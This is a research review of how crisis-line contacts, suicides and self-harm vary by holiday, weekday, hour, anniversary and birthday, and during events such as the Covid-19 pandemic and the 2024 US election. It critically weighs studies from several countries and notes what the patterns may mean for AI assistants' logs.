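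Calls can also become more serious without becoming more frequent. The manager of a hotline on California's Central Coast said in KCBX's *A Central Coast mental health hotline is getting “higher intensity” calls* (2023) that volume did not increase over the holidays but that calls were of "higher intensity and higher lethality". The hotline takes around 10,000 calls a year, or 27 a day, so a few very serious calls could shape a manager's impression of December. Average severity would also rise if people with milder troubles did not call.

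The share of calls that involve distress can mislead in the same way. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which tracks how US news outlets report on suicide and the holidays, describes a case from Brevard County, Florida. Over the Thanksgiving weekend of 2024, mental health calls made up a larger share of calls to an emergency phone line, while total calls fell. The share appears to have risen because there were fewer calls about other things.

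### Why five years of Dutch data show no yearly cycle

*Forecasting call and chat volumes at online helplines for mental health* (de Boer, Mérelle and colleagues, 2023), a far larger study, analysed around 250,000 chats and 175,000 calls to the Dutch suicide prevention line, 113, from 2017 to 2021. The long-term trend, the day of the week and the hour predicted demand, but monthly and yearly cycles did not do so significantly. This seems at first to count against any holiday effect.

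The team wanted to help 113 decide how many counsellors to schedule. They used several models to predict the number of chats and calls from one day to eight weeks ahead, then compared each forecast *F* with the actual number *A*. They measured accuracy by the mean absolute percentage error, the average of |*F* − *A*| / *A* over all forecasts. With an error of 10%, a typical forecast for a day with 200 chats was off by 20.

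| Model | What it uses | Error for chats, one day ahead | Error for calls, one day ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMA | Recent days, plus a repeating cycle | 8.3% | 10.8% |
| Last week's figure | The same weekday a week earlier | 11.6% | 15.7% |
| Linear model | A straight-line trend and the weekday | 12.8% | 15.0% |
| LSTM | A neural network trained on past days | 15.2% | 18.9% |

SARIMA, a standard statistical method for series with a repeating pattern, gave the most accurate short-term forecasts. The linear model was more accurate beyond about five weeks for calls and six for chats. For planning a rota two months ahead, the trend and the weekday therefore predicted demand as well as anything the team tried.

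These results don't show whether contacts change at Christmas. The models had no marker for public holidays, and a yearly cycle is poorly suited to detecting an effect that lasts four days. If 113 had the same Christmas pattern as the Trevor Project, with two days at 40% below normal and two at 20% above, its December total would fall by only about 1.3%. Contacts at 113 grew about two and a half times between 2017 and 2021, or roughly 2% a month, which would hide a drop of that size. De Boer and colleagues caution that five years of such fast growth make any yearly cycle hard to measure.

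The same records could show whether 113 receives fewer chats on Christmas Day. The typical forecast error for chats is 8%, so a 40% fall would stand out, and five Christmases would be enough to see whether it recurred. Someone would have to compare the forecasts with the actual counts on those dates.

In the United States, the obvious source is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 centres that people can call, text or message online. It could provide a far larger sample. *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that monthly contacts have often approached or exceeded 700,000 since late 2025. But monthly totals, like the Dutch yearly cycle, would hide a short dip and rebound.

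### Weekdays

The weekly pattern at 113 differs between phone calls and chats. Each weekday brings about 15% of the week's calls, and each weekend day about 12.7%. Chats are steady from Monday to Thursday, fall on Friday and again on Saturday, then rise on Sunday. Because of these differences, de Boer and colleagues recommend forecasting calls and chats separately.

Ambulance records capture more urgent need, including from people who would never ring a helpline. Bellamy, Wilcock and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and characteristics of ‘calls of despair’*, examined 40,870 emergency calls to the Yorkshire Ambulance Service in northern England in 2023 that involved suicidal ideation, drugs or alcohol. Drug and alcohol calls increased at weekends and were about 18% higher on Saturdays than on Mondays. Calls about suicidal ideation hardly varied by day of the week, with yearly totals ranging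 from 2,776 on Saturdays to 2,945 on Fridays.

Those steady totals conceal a large shift in the time of day, which emerges from adding up the team's three-hour counts:

| Time of call | Suicidal-ideation calls, average weekday | Average weekend day | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 6 a.m. | 489 | 658 | +35% |
| 6 a.m. to 9 a.m. | 148 | 165 | +11% |
| 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. | 1,240 | 953 | −23% |
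| 6 p.m. to midnight | 1,015 | 1,000 | −1% |
| Whole day | 2,893 | 2,776 | −4% |

*Each figure is the number of calls in 2023 for one day of the week, so an average of all Mondays' calls, all Tuesdays' calls and so on.*

The extra calls in the early hours of Saturday are probably related to Friday nights out and alcohol, although the study did not test this. Daily totals show no weekend difference, so a service that relied on them alone to plan staffing would have too few people on weekend nights.

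The figures also count calls rather than people. Among the callers the team could identify, 34 people together made 1,067 of the calls. A change in the habits of a few frequent callers could therefore look like a change in how many people are in crisis. The same would be true of calls to a small crisis line or of conversations with an assistant's heaviest users.

### Evenings and the small hours

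Phone calls to 113 stay level from 9 a.m. to 8 p.m., while chats peak clearly at around 8 p.m. Both drop between 1 and 5 a.m. De Boer and colleagues give no reason for the evening peak. The number of people awake is unlikely to explain it, since *The Mind After Midnight* reports that wakefulness in the US population reaches its highest level by 10 a.m. and stays there until 8 p.m. A simpler explanation is that many people who prefer to type are at work or school during the day and at home by 8 p.m., where they can chat without being overheard. The Dutch data cannot confirm this because the analysis did not separate callers by age or circumstances.

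The drop in contacts in the small hours is even easier to misread. *The Mind After Midnight* argues that hourly counts should account for how many people are awake. Suppose a line receives a fifth as many contacts at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m., but only a tenth as many people are awake. Each person awake is then twice as likely to make contact at 3 a.m.

Some evidence suggests that people who call at night are worse off. *Adult female callers' characteristics and mental health status*, a study of women who called a psychological hotline in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, found that late-night callers had a risk of high-risk behaviour about 5.3 times that of daytime callers, but that suicidal thoughts were more common in daytime calls. Severity at night therefore depends on which measure a line uses, and the number of serious calls may still be highest during the day.

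Night calls may also differ in theme from daytime calls. *Trauma-Informed Support in a Dementia Helpline* coded 198 call logs from a Scottish helpline for people affected by dementia. Safety was the most common theme between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m., appearing in 30 of 39 calls, while collaboration was the most common during the day. Only eight calls came between midnight and 6 a.m., so the finding applies mostly to the evening.

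### Distress, access and capacity

A crisis line records more contacts when more people are in distress, but also when more people know the number or find it easy to use. If the line counts only answered contacts, the count also rises when it has more staff.

The growth of 988 shows that the number of contacts depends on access as well as distress. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a review by the US Congress's auditors, found that monthly texts to 988 rose by 260% between July 2022 and September 2025, while calls rose by 87%. The rise in texts is too large to reflect distress alone. Officials told the auditors that advertising and a shorter questionnaire before online chats had increased demand. Access can also fall, as it did when a specialised service for LGBTQ+ young people closed in July 2025. KFF says the service had accounted for 10% of 988's contacts, and some of the people who would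 have used it may have stopped getting in touch.

A crisis line's capacity affects its published figures most when those figures count answered calls. *Utilization and Operational Performance of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* (Toro Ruilowa, Chea and colleagues, 2026) studied calls routed to centres in Nevada from January to November 2025. The share that the state's own centres answered ranged from 73% in February to 89% in August. If the same number of people had called in both months, answered calls would still have risen by 21%, as much as in the Trevor Project's rebound, even with no change in callers' distress.

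February was also Nevada's quietest month, with 3,267 calls, so high call volume cannot explain its low answer rate. Staffing might, but Toro Ruilowa and colleagues had no data on it. Volume peaked in July at 4,295 calls, 31% more than in February, or 19% more per day. Calls also averaged 21.6 minutes in July, compared with 14.5 in March, which would add to the staff's workload. The study covers less than a year and stops before December, so it cannot establish a seasonal cycle or test for a Christmas effect.

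If no counsellor in Nevada answers, 988 generally passes a call to a national backup centre after two minutes, and a text or chat after five, according to GAO. Between 10.5% and 12.1% of Nevada callers hung up before anyone answered, and a record of answered calls would omit them. Some may have changed their minds or lost the connection, as federal officials told GAO, so an abandoned call is not always a failure by the line.

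The Trevor Project counted incoming contacts, so a staff shortage on Christmas Day is unlikely to have caused its 40% fall. Staffing could have affected Samaritans' Christmas totals. Even incoming contacts are an imperfect measure of need. The Trevor Project found that fewer young people reached out at New Year, but the meta-analysis *Suicide risk on Christmas Eve, Christmas Day, New Year's Day* found that suicide deaths in the general population are a third higher on New Year's Day.

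### What may carry over to AI assistants

An assistant is never busy and does not need volunteers to work on Christmas Day, so apart from outages and message limits, its logs should reflect demand more closely than a record of answered calls can. Companies' counts of distressed conversations from 24 to 27 December could also help to test the Trevor Project's two explanations for why young people stay away from crisis lines on Christmas Day. If they stay away because relatives might overhear them, they could still type to an assistant silently and in private, and distressed conversations should fall less than calls do. If they stay away because they are enjoying themselves, distressed conversations with assistants should fall too.

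A service that people can use silently and privately at any hour may still see little use at night. In *Temporal Patterns of Engagement and Sentiment in a Suicide Prevention Mobile App*, Gabarron, Massicot and Denecke (2026) studied three years of records from one such app in Switzerland. People used its safety plan, a personal list of warning signs and ways to cope, most between 2 and 3 p.m. and least between midnight and 3 a.m. Their ratings of how close they felt to a crisis did not differ significantly by hour, but their writing was most negative at 11 p.m., with another low in the afternoon. People often prepare a safety plan in advance, so its daily pattern of use may differ from that of a conversation.

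These percentages should not be applied to AI assistants. People who contact a crisis line have already decided that they need help, and at 113 they must complete a questionnaire before they join the queue. Someone can mention a bereavement to an assistant halfway through a question about a train ticket. Users therefore bring milder and more practical troubles to assistants, and may never contact a crisis line. A 20% rebound among LGBTQ teenagers in 2018 is no basis for predicting the size of a rebound in ChatGPT or Claude conversations.

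When an assistant suggests that someone text 988, it may be sending them to a queue. GAO found that the average wait for a reply to a text ranged from 44 seconds in the best month to more than 12 minutes in the worst, while the average wait for a call never exceeded 39 seconds. On a busy night, calling may be faster for a user who can talk aloud. Some people who give up waiting may turn to an assistant instead, and a shortage of counsellors would then look like a rise in distress in the AI company's logs.

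## Death and self-harm records: which dates carry more risk

Suicides fall on Christmas Day in most countries studied and rise on New Year's Day. Contacts with most crisis lines also fall on Christmas Day but don't rise at New Year, and the Trevor Project's fell on both holidays. Suicides are also more common on Mondays, in spring and summer, and on some birthdays. These patterns reflect only the most severe outcomes, so they are a poor guide to how many people are lonely or grieving.

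### Christmas, New Year and Valentine's Day

*Suicide risk on Christmas Eve, Christmas Day, New Year's Day, and Valentine's Day* (Yeh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) combined 28 studies with about 2.19 million cases between 1969 and 2019. Eighteen studies counted suicide deaths and ten counted self-harm, including suicide attempts. It compared each holiday with the average day of the year.

| Date | Suicide deaths: relative risk | Self-harm: relative risk |
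|---|---|---|
| Christmas Eve | No significant difference | 0.74 (0.57–0.96) |
| Christmas Day | 0.83 (0.72–0.96) | No significant difference |
| New Year's Day | 1.33 (1.06–1.65) | 1.17 (1.03–1.34) |
| Valentine's Day | No significant difference | No significant difference |

*The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, the values reasonably compatible with the data. A range that includes 1 is compatible with no change.*

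*The timing of general population and patient suicide in England, 1997-2012*, by Cavanagh, Ibrahim and colleagues, found a peak on New Year's Day and a lower risk over Christmas. According to *Mondays and New Year's Day associated with peaks in suicide incidence*, a summary on the mental health research website National Elf Service, the study covered 73,591 suicides, with an average of about 12.6 a day overall, 9.2 on Christmas Day and 17.6 on New Year's Day.

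The Valentine's Day result comes from only five studies of deaths and five of self-harm, too few to rule out a small effect. Three of the self-harm studies did find a rise, and the median age in the study with the largest rise was 21. Relationship questions to Copilot peaked on Valentine's Day in 2025, but nothing in the death records suggests that such a peak means more suicides.

Yeh and colleagues compared Christmas with the average day of the whole year, so it could look safer than it is just because suicides are less common in winter. Hospital data from Basel, Switzerland, suggest that the season explains only a small part of the Christmas drop, at least for psychiatric emergencies. *Who is afraid of Christmas?* (Schneider, Liwinski and colleagues, 2023) analysed 18,044 emergency admissions to the city's psychiatric clinics from 2012 to 2021. The admission rate on 25 and 26 December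 was 0.75 times the rate on other days of the year and 0.77 times the rate on other days in December. Only about 76 admissions fell on those two dates, so the true drop could be much smaller or larger.

Easter had nearly the same effect in Basel (0.79), which suggests that the fall is not limited to Christmas. Schneider and colleagues also reviewed 25 earlier studies and found no increase in the use of psychiatric emergency services at Christmas. Admissions of all kinds in Basel were lowest in December and highest in January, which the team describes as a rebound. But emergency admissions only count people who sought help or were brought in, so some people may have been just as ill on Christmas Day and waited.

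### How solid is the New Year figure?

Yeh and colleagues found some signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results are more likely to be published. Small studies need a large effect to look striking, so publication bias tends to make published small studies report bigger effects than large ones. Egger's test, which checks for that pattern, was positive for New Year's Day (p = 0.011 for its share of annual suicides). Studies that covered more years also tended to find a smaller share of suicides on the day. However, when the team estimated how many studies were missing, they found none, and the result pointed in the same direction when they analysed only studies without a significant finding. The rise is therefore probably real, but 33% may be too high.

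Countries also vary widely around the average. An ordinary day accounts for 0.27% of a year's suicides. New Year's Day accounted for 0.93% in Colombia, 0.54% in Sweden and 0.50% in Mexico, while South Korea and Switzerland had no increase. Colombia and Mexico were also exceptions in having more suicides than usual on Christmas Day.

Clerks could also inflate the figure by entering 1 January when they know the year of a death but not the day. A relative risk of 1.33 on one day adds about 0.09% to a year's suicides, so misdating fewer than one death in 1,000 could account for the whole excess. People who die by suicide while alone may not be found for some time, so the date is more likely to be unknown than for a death in hospital.

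No study reviewed here directly tests whether 1 January is used as a default date of death. Funeral Service Times (2019), a UK trade magazine, published average daily deaths from all causes for 2005 to 2017. There were 1,714 on 31 December, 1,728 on 1 January and 1,706 on 2 January, so 1 January had about 18 more deaths, or 1%, than the average of the days on either side. An excess this small rules out widespread use of 1 January as a default, but it could easily include the five extra suicides in the English data, whether or not their dates are correct.

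The self-harm results are better evidence that misdating is not the whole explanation, because the date a patient arrives at a hospital is known, and self-harm still rose by 17% on New Year's Day. Yeh and colleagues mention a different recording problem. Deaths over a holiday may be confirmed late because many hospitals are closed, which could move recorded deaths from the holiday to later days.

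### Mondays and holidays in 26 countries

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Association of holidays and the day of the week with suicide risk*, analysed 1.7 million suicides in 740 places across 26 countries and territories. They adjusted for season, temperature and long-term trends, and estimated the effects of weekdays and holidays together, so a New Year's Day on a Monday would not count twice. Two-thirds of the deaths were in Japan, and several countries contributed only one city.

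On New Year's Day, the relative risk ranged from 0.93 in Japan (0.75–1.14) to 1.93 in Chile (1.31–2.85). The paper's discussion describes an increase in all countries, but the Japanese estimate is below 1. In Asian countries, the risk stayed high for one or two days after. The Chilean figure comes from one city over seven years. About 13 suicides would be expected there on seven ordinary days, so the near-doubling means roughly 13 more over seven New Year's Days.

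Risk on Christmas Day varied even more, from 0.54 in Switzerland to 1.89 in South Africa. It generally fell in Europe and North America and rose slightly in Central and South America. This helps explain why Yeh and colleagues found a clear fall at Christmas, since 24 of their 28 studies came from Europe and North America. An assistant with users worldwide therefore can't plan for a single Christmas effect. For many users, another holiday may matter more. Lee and colleagues studied Lunar New Year in China, South Korea and Taiwan and found a change only in South Korea, where suicides fell.

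On other national holidays, the relative risk ranged from 0.80 in the UK to 1.14 in Chile. In Central and South America, risk generally rose one or two days after these holidays, according to the paper's summary. Its detailed results show a similar delayed rise in many countries, most clearly among men and in Europe and Asia. The delay resembles the post-holiday rebound in crisis-line contacts, although the paper covers different people and far rarer events.

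Monday had the highest risk of any weekday in every country, ranging from 1.02 times Wednesday's risk in Costa Rica to 1.17 times in Chile. Risk was lowest on weekends in most of North America, Europe and Asia, but it was higher on weekends than on weekdays in South and Central America, Finland and South Africa. Cavanagh and colleagues found a higher Monday risk among psychiatric patients who were over 50 or lived alone.

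Some deaths recorded on Monday may have happened over the weekend, when the offices that register deaths are closed. To test the effect of this, Lee and colleagues simulated different amounts of misdating. The Monday peak held up when under 10% of Monday's deaths were misdated, but at 20% it shrank in the overall result. The peak is small enough that errors in the recorded dates can affect it.

### The spring peak and the Christmas myth

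Most of the year-round studies that Schneider and colleagues reviewed found a peak in spring, not in winter as is popularly believed, and some put it in May or June. *Increase in Search Interest for "Suicide" and "Depression"* (Stańdo, Fechner and colleagues, 2022) cites Polish police figures for 2019 to 2021, in which suicides were 10 to 20% above the monthly average in May, June and July and 12 to 15% below it in February. Schneider and colleagues' review included only one study of adolescents, which found that suicide attempts were lowest in December and highest in January. School terms might explain that pattern, but a single study is weak evidence.

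In the United States the peak came later in 2024. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Lowest Suicide Rate Is in December* ranks August first and July second for average daily suicides, and December last. Australia's rate is also lower in winter, in June and July. The centre's research director, Dan Romer, attributes the low American rate in December mostly to winter, not the holidays. A low December total is therefore good evidence against a Christmas surge, though it does little to show that Christmas protects anyone.

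In a 2023 survey by the centre, four out of five American adults wrongly chose December as the month with the most suicides. The centre has also tracked newspaper stories about suicide and the holidays since 1999. Its *Suicide rate is low during the holidays but the holiday suicide myth persists* reports that 19 stories repeated the myth in the 2024–25 season and 82 corrected it. In the previous season, 15 of 26 stories repeated it. But 80 of the 82 corrections in 2024–25 were reprints of one advice column, and counting that column once leaves three corrections against 19 stories that repeated the myth.

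Reports of a suicide epidemic or a seasonal rise may contribute to contagion, in which exposure to coverage of suicide leads to further suicides, so the American guidelines for journalists advise against such reports. An assistant would make the same mistake if it wrongly told a lonely user in December that suicides peak at that time of year.

### Anniversaries of a death

Swedish registers link people to their parents and record when each died, so researchers can test whether suicide risk changes around the anniversary of a parent's death. *Suicide Around the Anniversary of a Parent's Death in Sweden* studied 7,694 adults who had lost a parent and later died by suicide. It used each person as their own control, comparing the day of the suicide with the same weekday in the other weeks of that month. For someone who died on Monday 8 March 2010, the comparison days were the other four Mondays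 in March.

Women's odds of suicide were 1.67 times their usual level from the anniversary to two days after it (1.07–2.62). Men's odds were 0.57 times their usual level on the anniversary and the day before (0.36–0.92). The rise among women was largest in the first five years after the death and among those who had lost their mother.

These results depend on very few people. Only 16 of the 7,694 suicides (eight women and eight men) fell on the anniversary itself, compared with about 21 expected by chance. The researchers also tested 29 overlapping periods for each sex, which makes it more likely that at least one would look significant by luck.

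Parents who have lost a child show a similar difference between the sexes, though the measure is death from any cause. Among 48,666 Swedish parents who lost a child under 18, mothers' death rate in the week of the anniversary was 1.46 times the usual rate (0.98–2.17). For mothers whose child had lived past the first birthday, it was 1.89 times (0.97–3.67). Heart disease and suicide were over-represented among the causes. Fathers' death rate was 0.60 times the usual rate (0.34–1.03). All three ranges include 1, so chance could account for each result. There was no significant rise around the child's date of birth.

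Younger people may react more strongly to the anniversary of a parent's death. *Substance use disorder and suicide-related behaviour around dates of parental death* (Hiyoshi, Berg and colleagues, 2022) followed 1.86 million Swedes aged 12 to 24. The rate of suicidal behaviour, most of it non-fatal, was about three times as high among bereaved young men in the month after the first anniversary (3.18, 1.32–7.66). Among young women, it rose in the months of the first and second anniversaries. Their risk of a substance use disorder also rose in the month before each anniversary, which suggests that anticipating the day can be as hard as the day itself. The team cautions that few people had these outcomes.

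Danish researchers found no such pattern. *Investigating risk of self-harm and suicide on anniversaries after bereavement by suicide* compared the six weeks on either side of death anniversaries and the dead person's birthdays with the rest of the year. In those weeks, the rate of self-harm or suicide was the same as at other times for people bereaved by suicide (rate ratio 1.00, 0.87–1.16) and 4% higher for people bereaved in other ways (1.04, 1.00–1.08).

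The Swedish and Danish results can be reconciled. If risk rose by 67% for three days, as in the Swedish women, the average over a twelve-week window would rise by only about 2%, and by less in a group that included men. The Danish study could not have detected so small an increase, but it is evidence against the idea that bereaved people face a month or more of much higher risk around every anniversary. A recent loss had a much larger effect, with the rate nearly double (1.95) in the first 30 days after a death from causes other than suicide. For an assistant, "my mother died last week" is therefore a stronger warning than "my mother died five years ago today".

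### Birthdays

The evidence on birthdays covers far more deaths. *Suicides and accidents on birthdays* (Matsubayashi and Ueda, 2016) found that people in Japan were 50% more likely to die by suicide on their birthday than on any other date. *Higher Risk of Suicide on Milestone Birthdays* (Matsubayashi, Lee and Ueda, 2019) analyzed each birthday separately using the same records, which included about a million suicides from 1974 to 2014. The relative risk was 2.30 on the 20th birthday, which then marked adulthood in Japan, and averaged 1.32 on other birthdays. Risk was also high for men turning 30, 40 or 60 and for women turning 77 (2.54). Earlier studies in Japan, Switzerland, and England and Wales found increases of 6% to 40% on birthdays.

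The rise at 60 occurred only among men, and 60 is a common retirement age in Japan, so retirement may explain it better than the birthday does. Other peaks, such as those on men's 36th and 52nd birthdays, have no obvious meaning, and with 76 birthdays to examine, some would stand out by chance.

Along with suicides, deaths from traffic accidents, falls, drowning and choking rose on birthdays in Japan. Matsubayashi and Ueda attribute the rise in accidental deaths partly to celebrations and drinking. In Switzerland, deaths from all causes were 13.8% higher on birthdays, according to an abstract published by Medical Xpress (2012), and deaths from cancer were also higher. A birthday seems unlikely to bring on a death from cancer, so recording errors may explain part of the Swiss figure.

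### The broken-promise explanation and its rivals

Researchers most often explain these patterns by the broken-promise effect, an idea the sociologist Howard Gabennesch proposed in 1988. Holidays, weekends and new years seem to raise hopes that life will improve, and people in despair may hold off on harming themselves while that hope lasts. When the new week or year begins and nothing has changed, the disappointment can make them feel worse. This explains the rise on Mondays and New Year's Day, and perhaps on 20th birthdays in Japan, but not why weekends are riskier in Finland and much of Latin America.

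Alcohol fits those exceptions better. Lee and colleagues point to heavy weekend drinking in Finland, and to studies in Colombia and Brazil that link drinking to suicides on weekends and holidays. Pattani (2026) reports in *Hidden Risk*, for KFF Health News, that alcohol is involved in about a third of suicides in the United States. Many people drink on New Year's Eve, but alcohol is a weaker explanation for Mondays. If alcohol drives the New Year peak, the extra deaths should be concentrated in the early hours of 1 January, whereas disappointment with the new year would spread them through that day and the next. Records that include the hour could help separate the two explanations.

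Belonging could explain the fall at Christmas without any broken promise, since visits and shared meals may protect people who are usually alone. In England, risk over the Christmas period fell by 40% among women and 20% among men. Lee and colleagues note that women tend to have larger support networks and gain more from them, which would fit the larger fall among women. If company prevents suicides, the fall need not be followed by a matching rise.

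Simple postponement, by contrast, would mean that the missing deaths occur within days. Totals for single dates can't test this, because the fall around Christmas often lasts several days. Suicides are about a third higher than on an ordinary day on New Year's Day and only a sixth lower on Christmas Day. A fair test would compare the total from about 20 December to mid-January with the seasonal norm. One study of major American holidays, reviewed by Schneider and colleagues, found a rise afterwards only for New Year and the Fourth of July, which is evidence against postponement as a general rule. More than one of these mechanisms may be at work, and death records contain almost nothing about motive.

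### Why deaths are a poor measure of loneliness and grief

Suicides are too rare for their numbers to show how common ordinary unhappiness is. In England, the New Year excess was about five deaths in a population of around 50 million. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2019 YouGov survey in which 26% of British people said the Christmas period was bad for their mental health and 36% said it was good for it, so millions of people can have a miserable Christmas even in a week when suicides fall. They also cite an earlier review, which found that mood and alcohol problems worsened over Christmas even as fewer people used psychiatric emergency services.

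Death records also represent some groups much better than others. Men accounted for 75% of the English suicides, although women attempt suicide more often. Patterns in deaths therefore mostly reflect men, and could miss a week when risk rises for women or teenagers.

Suicides also tended to occur during the day and attempts late in the evening, according to earlier research cited by Stańdo and colleagues. Their own study tracked Google searches for "suicide" and "depression" in Poland, Germany, Italy and Great Britain over 47 weeks. Searches usually peaked late in the evening or around midnight and, except in Italy, at weekends, when suicides in most of Europe are least frequent. Google reports these searches as a share of all searches, so some of the late-night peak may reflect a drop in searches on other topics. Even so, the timing of these searches may match when people ask an assistant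 about suicide more closely than the timing of deaths does.

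## Before-and-after studies of sudden events

Researchers usually get only one chance to study a pandemic, an election result or the withdrawal of a chatbot, whereas Christmas recurs every year. They compare the weeks before and after the event and consider what else changed. Calls to helplines rose by about a third early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and contacts to one US crisis service rose almost eightfold on the day after the 2024 presidential election. Most news events had far less effect. People also turned to chatbots during the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and some grieved in public when a company altered or withdrew one. Studies of those cases mostly measured messages and posts, not users' health.

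### How the comparison works

A before-and-after comparison rules out people's fixed traits as the cause of a change, but not the season, a service's growth or publicity that brings in new callers. Researchers therefore often add a second comparison, a method called difference-in-differences. If a helpline's calls rise by 15% between February and April of the event year, and by 5% between the same months of an ordinary year, the estimated effect of the event is the difference, 10 percentage points. This assumes that calls would have followed the ordinary pattern without the event, which is doubtful for a helpline that has just started to advertise.

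### Helplines during the pandemic

*Mental health concerns during the COVID-19 pandemic as revealed by helpline calls* (Brülhart, Klotzbücher and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study of this kind, covering 8 million calls to 23 helplines in Europe, the United States, China, Hong Kong, Israel and Lebanon. It counts weeks from the day each country passed one recorded infection per 100,000 people. Calls were 13.5% above their earlier level in week 3 and peaked at 35% above it in week 6 (95% confidence interval 23–48%). By week 11 the excess had shrunk to about 6%, which could be due to chance.

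Several helplines could not answer all the extra calls at first and added capacity gradually. Attempted calls therefore probably rose by more than 35%, and the rise may have come before week 6.

For 12 of the helplines, the team also had records of what people called about. During the first wave, the share of calls about fear and loneliness rose, and the share about relationship problems fell. The last column below shows how the number of calls on each topic would have changed if total calls had risen by 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration.

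| Topic | Share before the outbreak | Share in the first wave | Calls for every 100 earlier calls, if the total rose by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 37% | 34.5% | 41 |
| Loneliness | 20% | 21.5% | 26 |
| Fear, including fear of infection | 13% | 15.4% | 18 |

Brülhart and colleagues conclude that pandemic worries seem to have replaced older anxieties instead of making them worse. The share of calls about each topic fits that conclusion, but the number of calls fits it less well. Once total calls were more than about 7% above normal, there were more calls than before even about relationships.

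The number of calls about suicide probably rose roughly in line with the total in the first wave, since their share did not change significantly. In later waves, their share fell by 0.6 percentage points in Germany and 0.9 in France. Changes also differed between groups. The share of calls about violence rose by 0.9 points among women under 30 but fell slightly among callers overall.

Calls to the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, the forerunner of 988, stayed at their 2019 level of around 32,000 a week during the first wave of Covid-19 and passed 35,000 only in late 2020. Calls to the Disaster Distress Helpline, however, rose from about 500 a week to about 3,000. Brülhart and colleagues suggest that more immediate worries about the virus displaced older ones, but they also mention that the disaster line advertised its help for people affected by the pandemic. Some of the rise must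 be due to this advertising.

Government policy may have mattered too. The paper's abstract links stricter containment measures to more suicide-related calls, and more generous income support to fewer. But neither link was statistically significant in the American data over the whole period to March 2021.

### More calls from fewer people

Calls to a helpline can rise even as the number of callers falls. *Behavior of Callers to a Crisis Helpline* (Turkington, Mulvenna and colleagues, 2020) used records from Samaritans Ireland to compare four weeks before Ireland's first confirmed COVID-19 case with four weeks of lockdown. Calls rose by 11%, from 41,648 to 46,043, while the number of callers fell by 16%, from 3,752 to 3,147.

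The team sorted callers into five types by how often and how long they called. Multiplying the number of people in each type by their average number of calls shows where the increase came from:

| Type of caller | People before | Calls before | People in lockdown | Calls in lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency (around 400 calls each) | 35 | 14,868 | 44 | 17,429 |
| Regular (22 to 26 calls each) | 712 | 15,692 | 695 | 18,398 |
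| All others | 3,005 | 11,088 | 2,408 | 10,216 |
| Total | 3,752 | 41,648 | 3,147 | 46,043 |

Fewer than 750 people accounted for the whole increase. The number of other callers fell, and so did the number of calls they made. Turkington and colleagues suggest that existing callers relied on the line more because they were isolated and had lost other support, and Samaritans Ireland had itself stopped meeting people face to face. The records can't show why the occasional callers stayed away. They may have been coping, or they may have been stuck at home with relatives who could overhear them, as the Trevor Project suggested young people were at Christmas.

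The average call also lengthened, from 10.3 to 11.8 minutes. Calls of over ten minutes increased by 6.1%, but they had increased by 2.1% between the same weeks of 2019, so about a third of that change might have happened anyway. During lockdown, the average call was longest around 3 or 4 a.m. The team questions whether the hourly differences, of three to five minutes, matter in practice.

### Novelty and danger

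In Malta, which has about half a million people, calls to the national mental health helpline followed news of the pandemic more closely than its death toll. *Reaching out for Help* (Scerri, Sammut et al., 2021) examined 2,908 calls made from January to October 2020. The helpline received 973 calls in April, when four people died of Covid-19, and nearly two-thirds of those calls came in the fortnight around the first deaths. It received only 328 calls in October, when 27 people died.

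The most common reasons for calling also changed, from anxiety, distress, depression and loneliness in spring to requests for information in the autumn. People had probably grown used to the virus by then, although the records contain no direct evidence of that.

Calls to Austria's emergency telephone service rose more modestly, by 11%, from 153,320 in 2019 to 170,628 in 2020, according to Humer, Pieh and colleagues (2021) in *Telephone Emergency Service 142 (TelefonSeelsorge) during the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Counsellors who had worked there before 2020 remembered nine of 14 topics, including loneliness, mental health, work, relationships and suicide, coming up more often than before the pandemic. They remembered refugees, sexuality and pregnancy coming up less often, and noticed no change for violence or requests for information. Their memories are weaker evidence of how topics changed than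 the call records that Brülhart and colleagues used.

### News events and an election

De Boer and colleagues examined chats and calls to the Dutch line 113 around major news events and found that most events, including national political news, had little effect or one that lasted only a day or two. The death by suicide of an internationally known artist had no visible effect on contacts, but after a well-known Dutch author died by suicide, chats rose significantly, especially in the first week. The team could study only one such death in the Netherlands, so the contrast suggests, but does not establish, that closeness to the audience matters.

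The day after the US presidential election of 5 November 2024, contacts to the Trevor Project's phone, text and chat services for LGBTQ+ young people were nearly 700% above the level of the preceding weeks, an exceptionally large rise (The Trevor Project, 2024). Its first count, made early that morning, had put the rise at about 125%, so a service that set the day's staffing by the first few hours would have had far too few staff.

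The charity gave no raw counts and did not say how many weeks it used for comparison. Weekday differences are far too small to produce an eightfold rise, but repeated attempts by the same people to reach the line, or wide sharing of its number that day, could account for part of it. The charity also campaigns on LGBTQ+ policy and later cited the figure in an appeal to lawmakers, so it had a reason to publicise a large number.

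It also reported that election-related content in conversations rose by nearly 5,200%. If that figure counts conversations, the election accounts for the whole surge only if about 13% of conversations mentioned it beforehand. If fewer did, the number of conversations that did not mention the election must have risen too.

Some of the worry came before the vote. The Trevor Project (2024) reported in a separate release that election-related conversations on 3 and 4 November were nearly 200% above their level of the previous few days. The inauguration, whose date and outcome everyone knew by then, had a much smaller effect. The Trevor Project (2025) reported that contacts the day after it were 46% above typical levels. These figures cover only LGBTQ+ young people who use one charity, so they are little evidence of how the election affected anyone else.

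### Chatbots in a pandemic

Chatbot records from emergencies are scarcer than helpline records and harder to compare with normal times. *User-Chatbot Conversations During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chin, Lima and colleagues, 2023) examines SimSimi, a small-talk chatbot that picks its replies from more than 100 million earlier conversations. The researchers searched its 2020 and 2021 records from five countries for words such as "covid", "lockdown" and "vaccine", and grouped 19,782 messages into 6,594 short exchanges.

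Questions to the chatbot about Covid-19 were the largest theme, at 30.6% of all exchanges. Another 16.0% were about the disease's physical and psychological effects: fear (5.7% of all exchanges), symptoms (5.6%) and deaths (4.7%). Users in lockdown complained of boredom, and some wished the chatbot good health. Many questions were casual, such as whether SimSimi had heard of the virus, but others came from people with a fever who wondered whether they had caught it.

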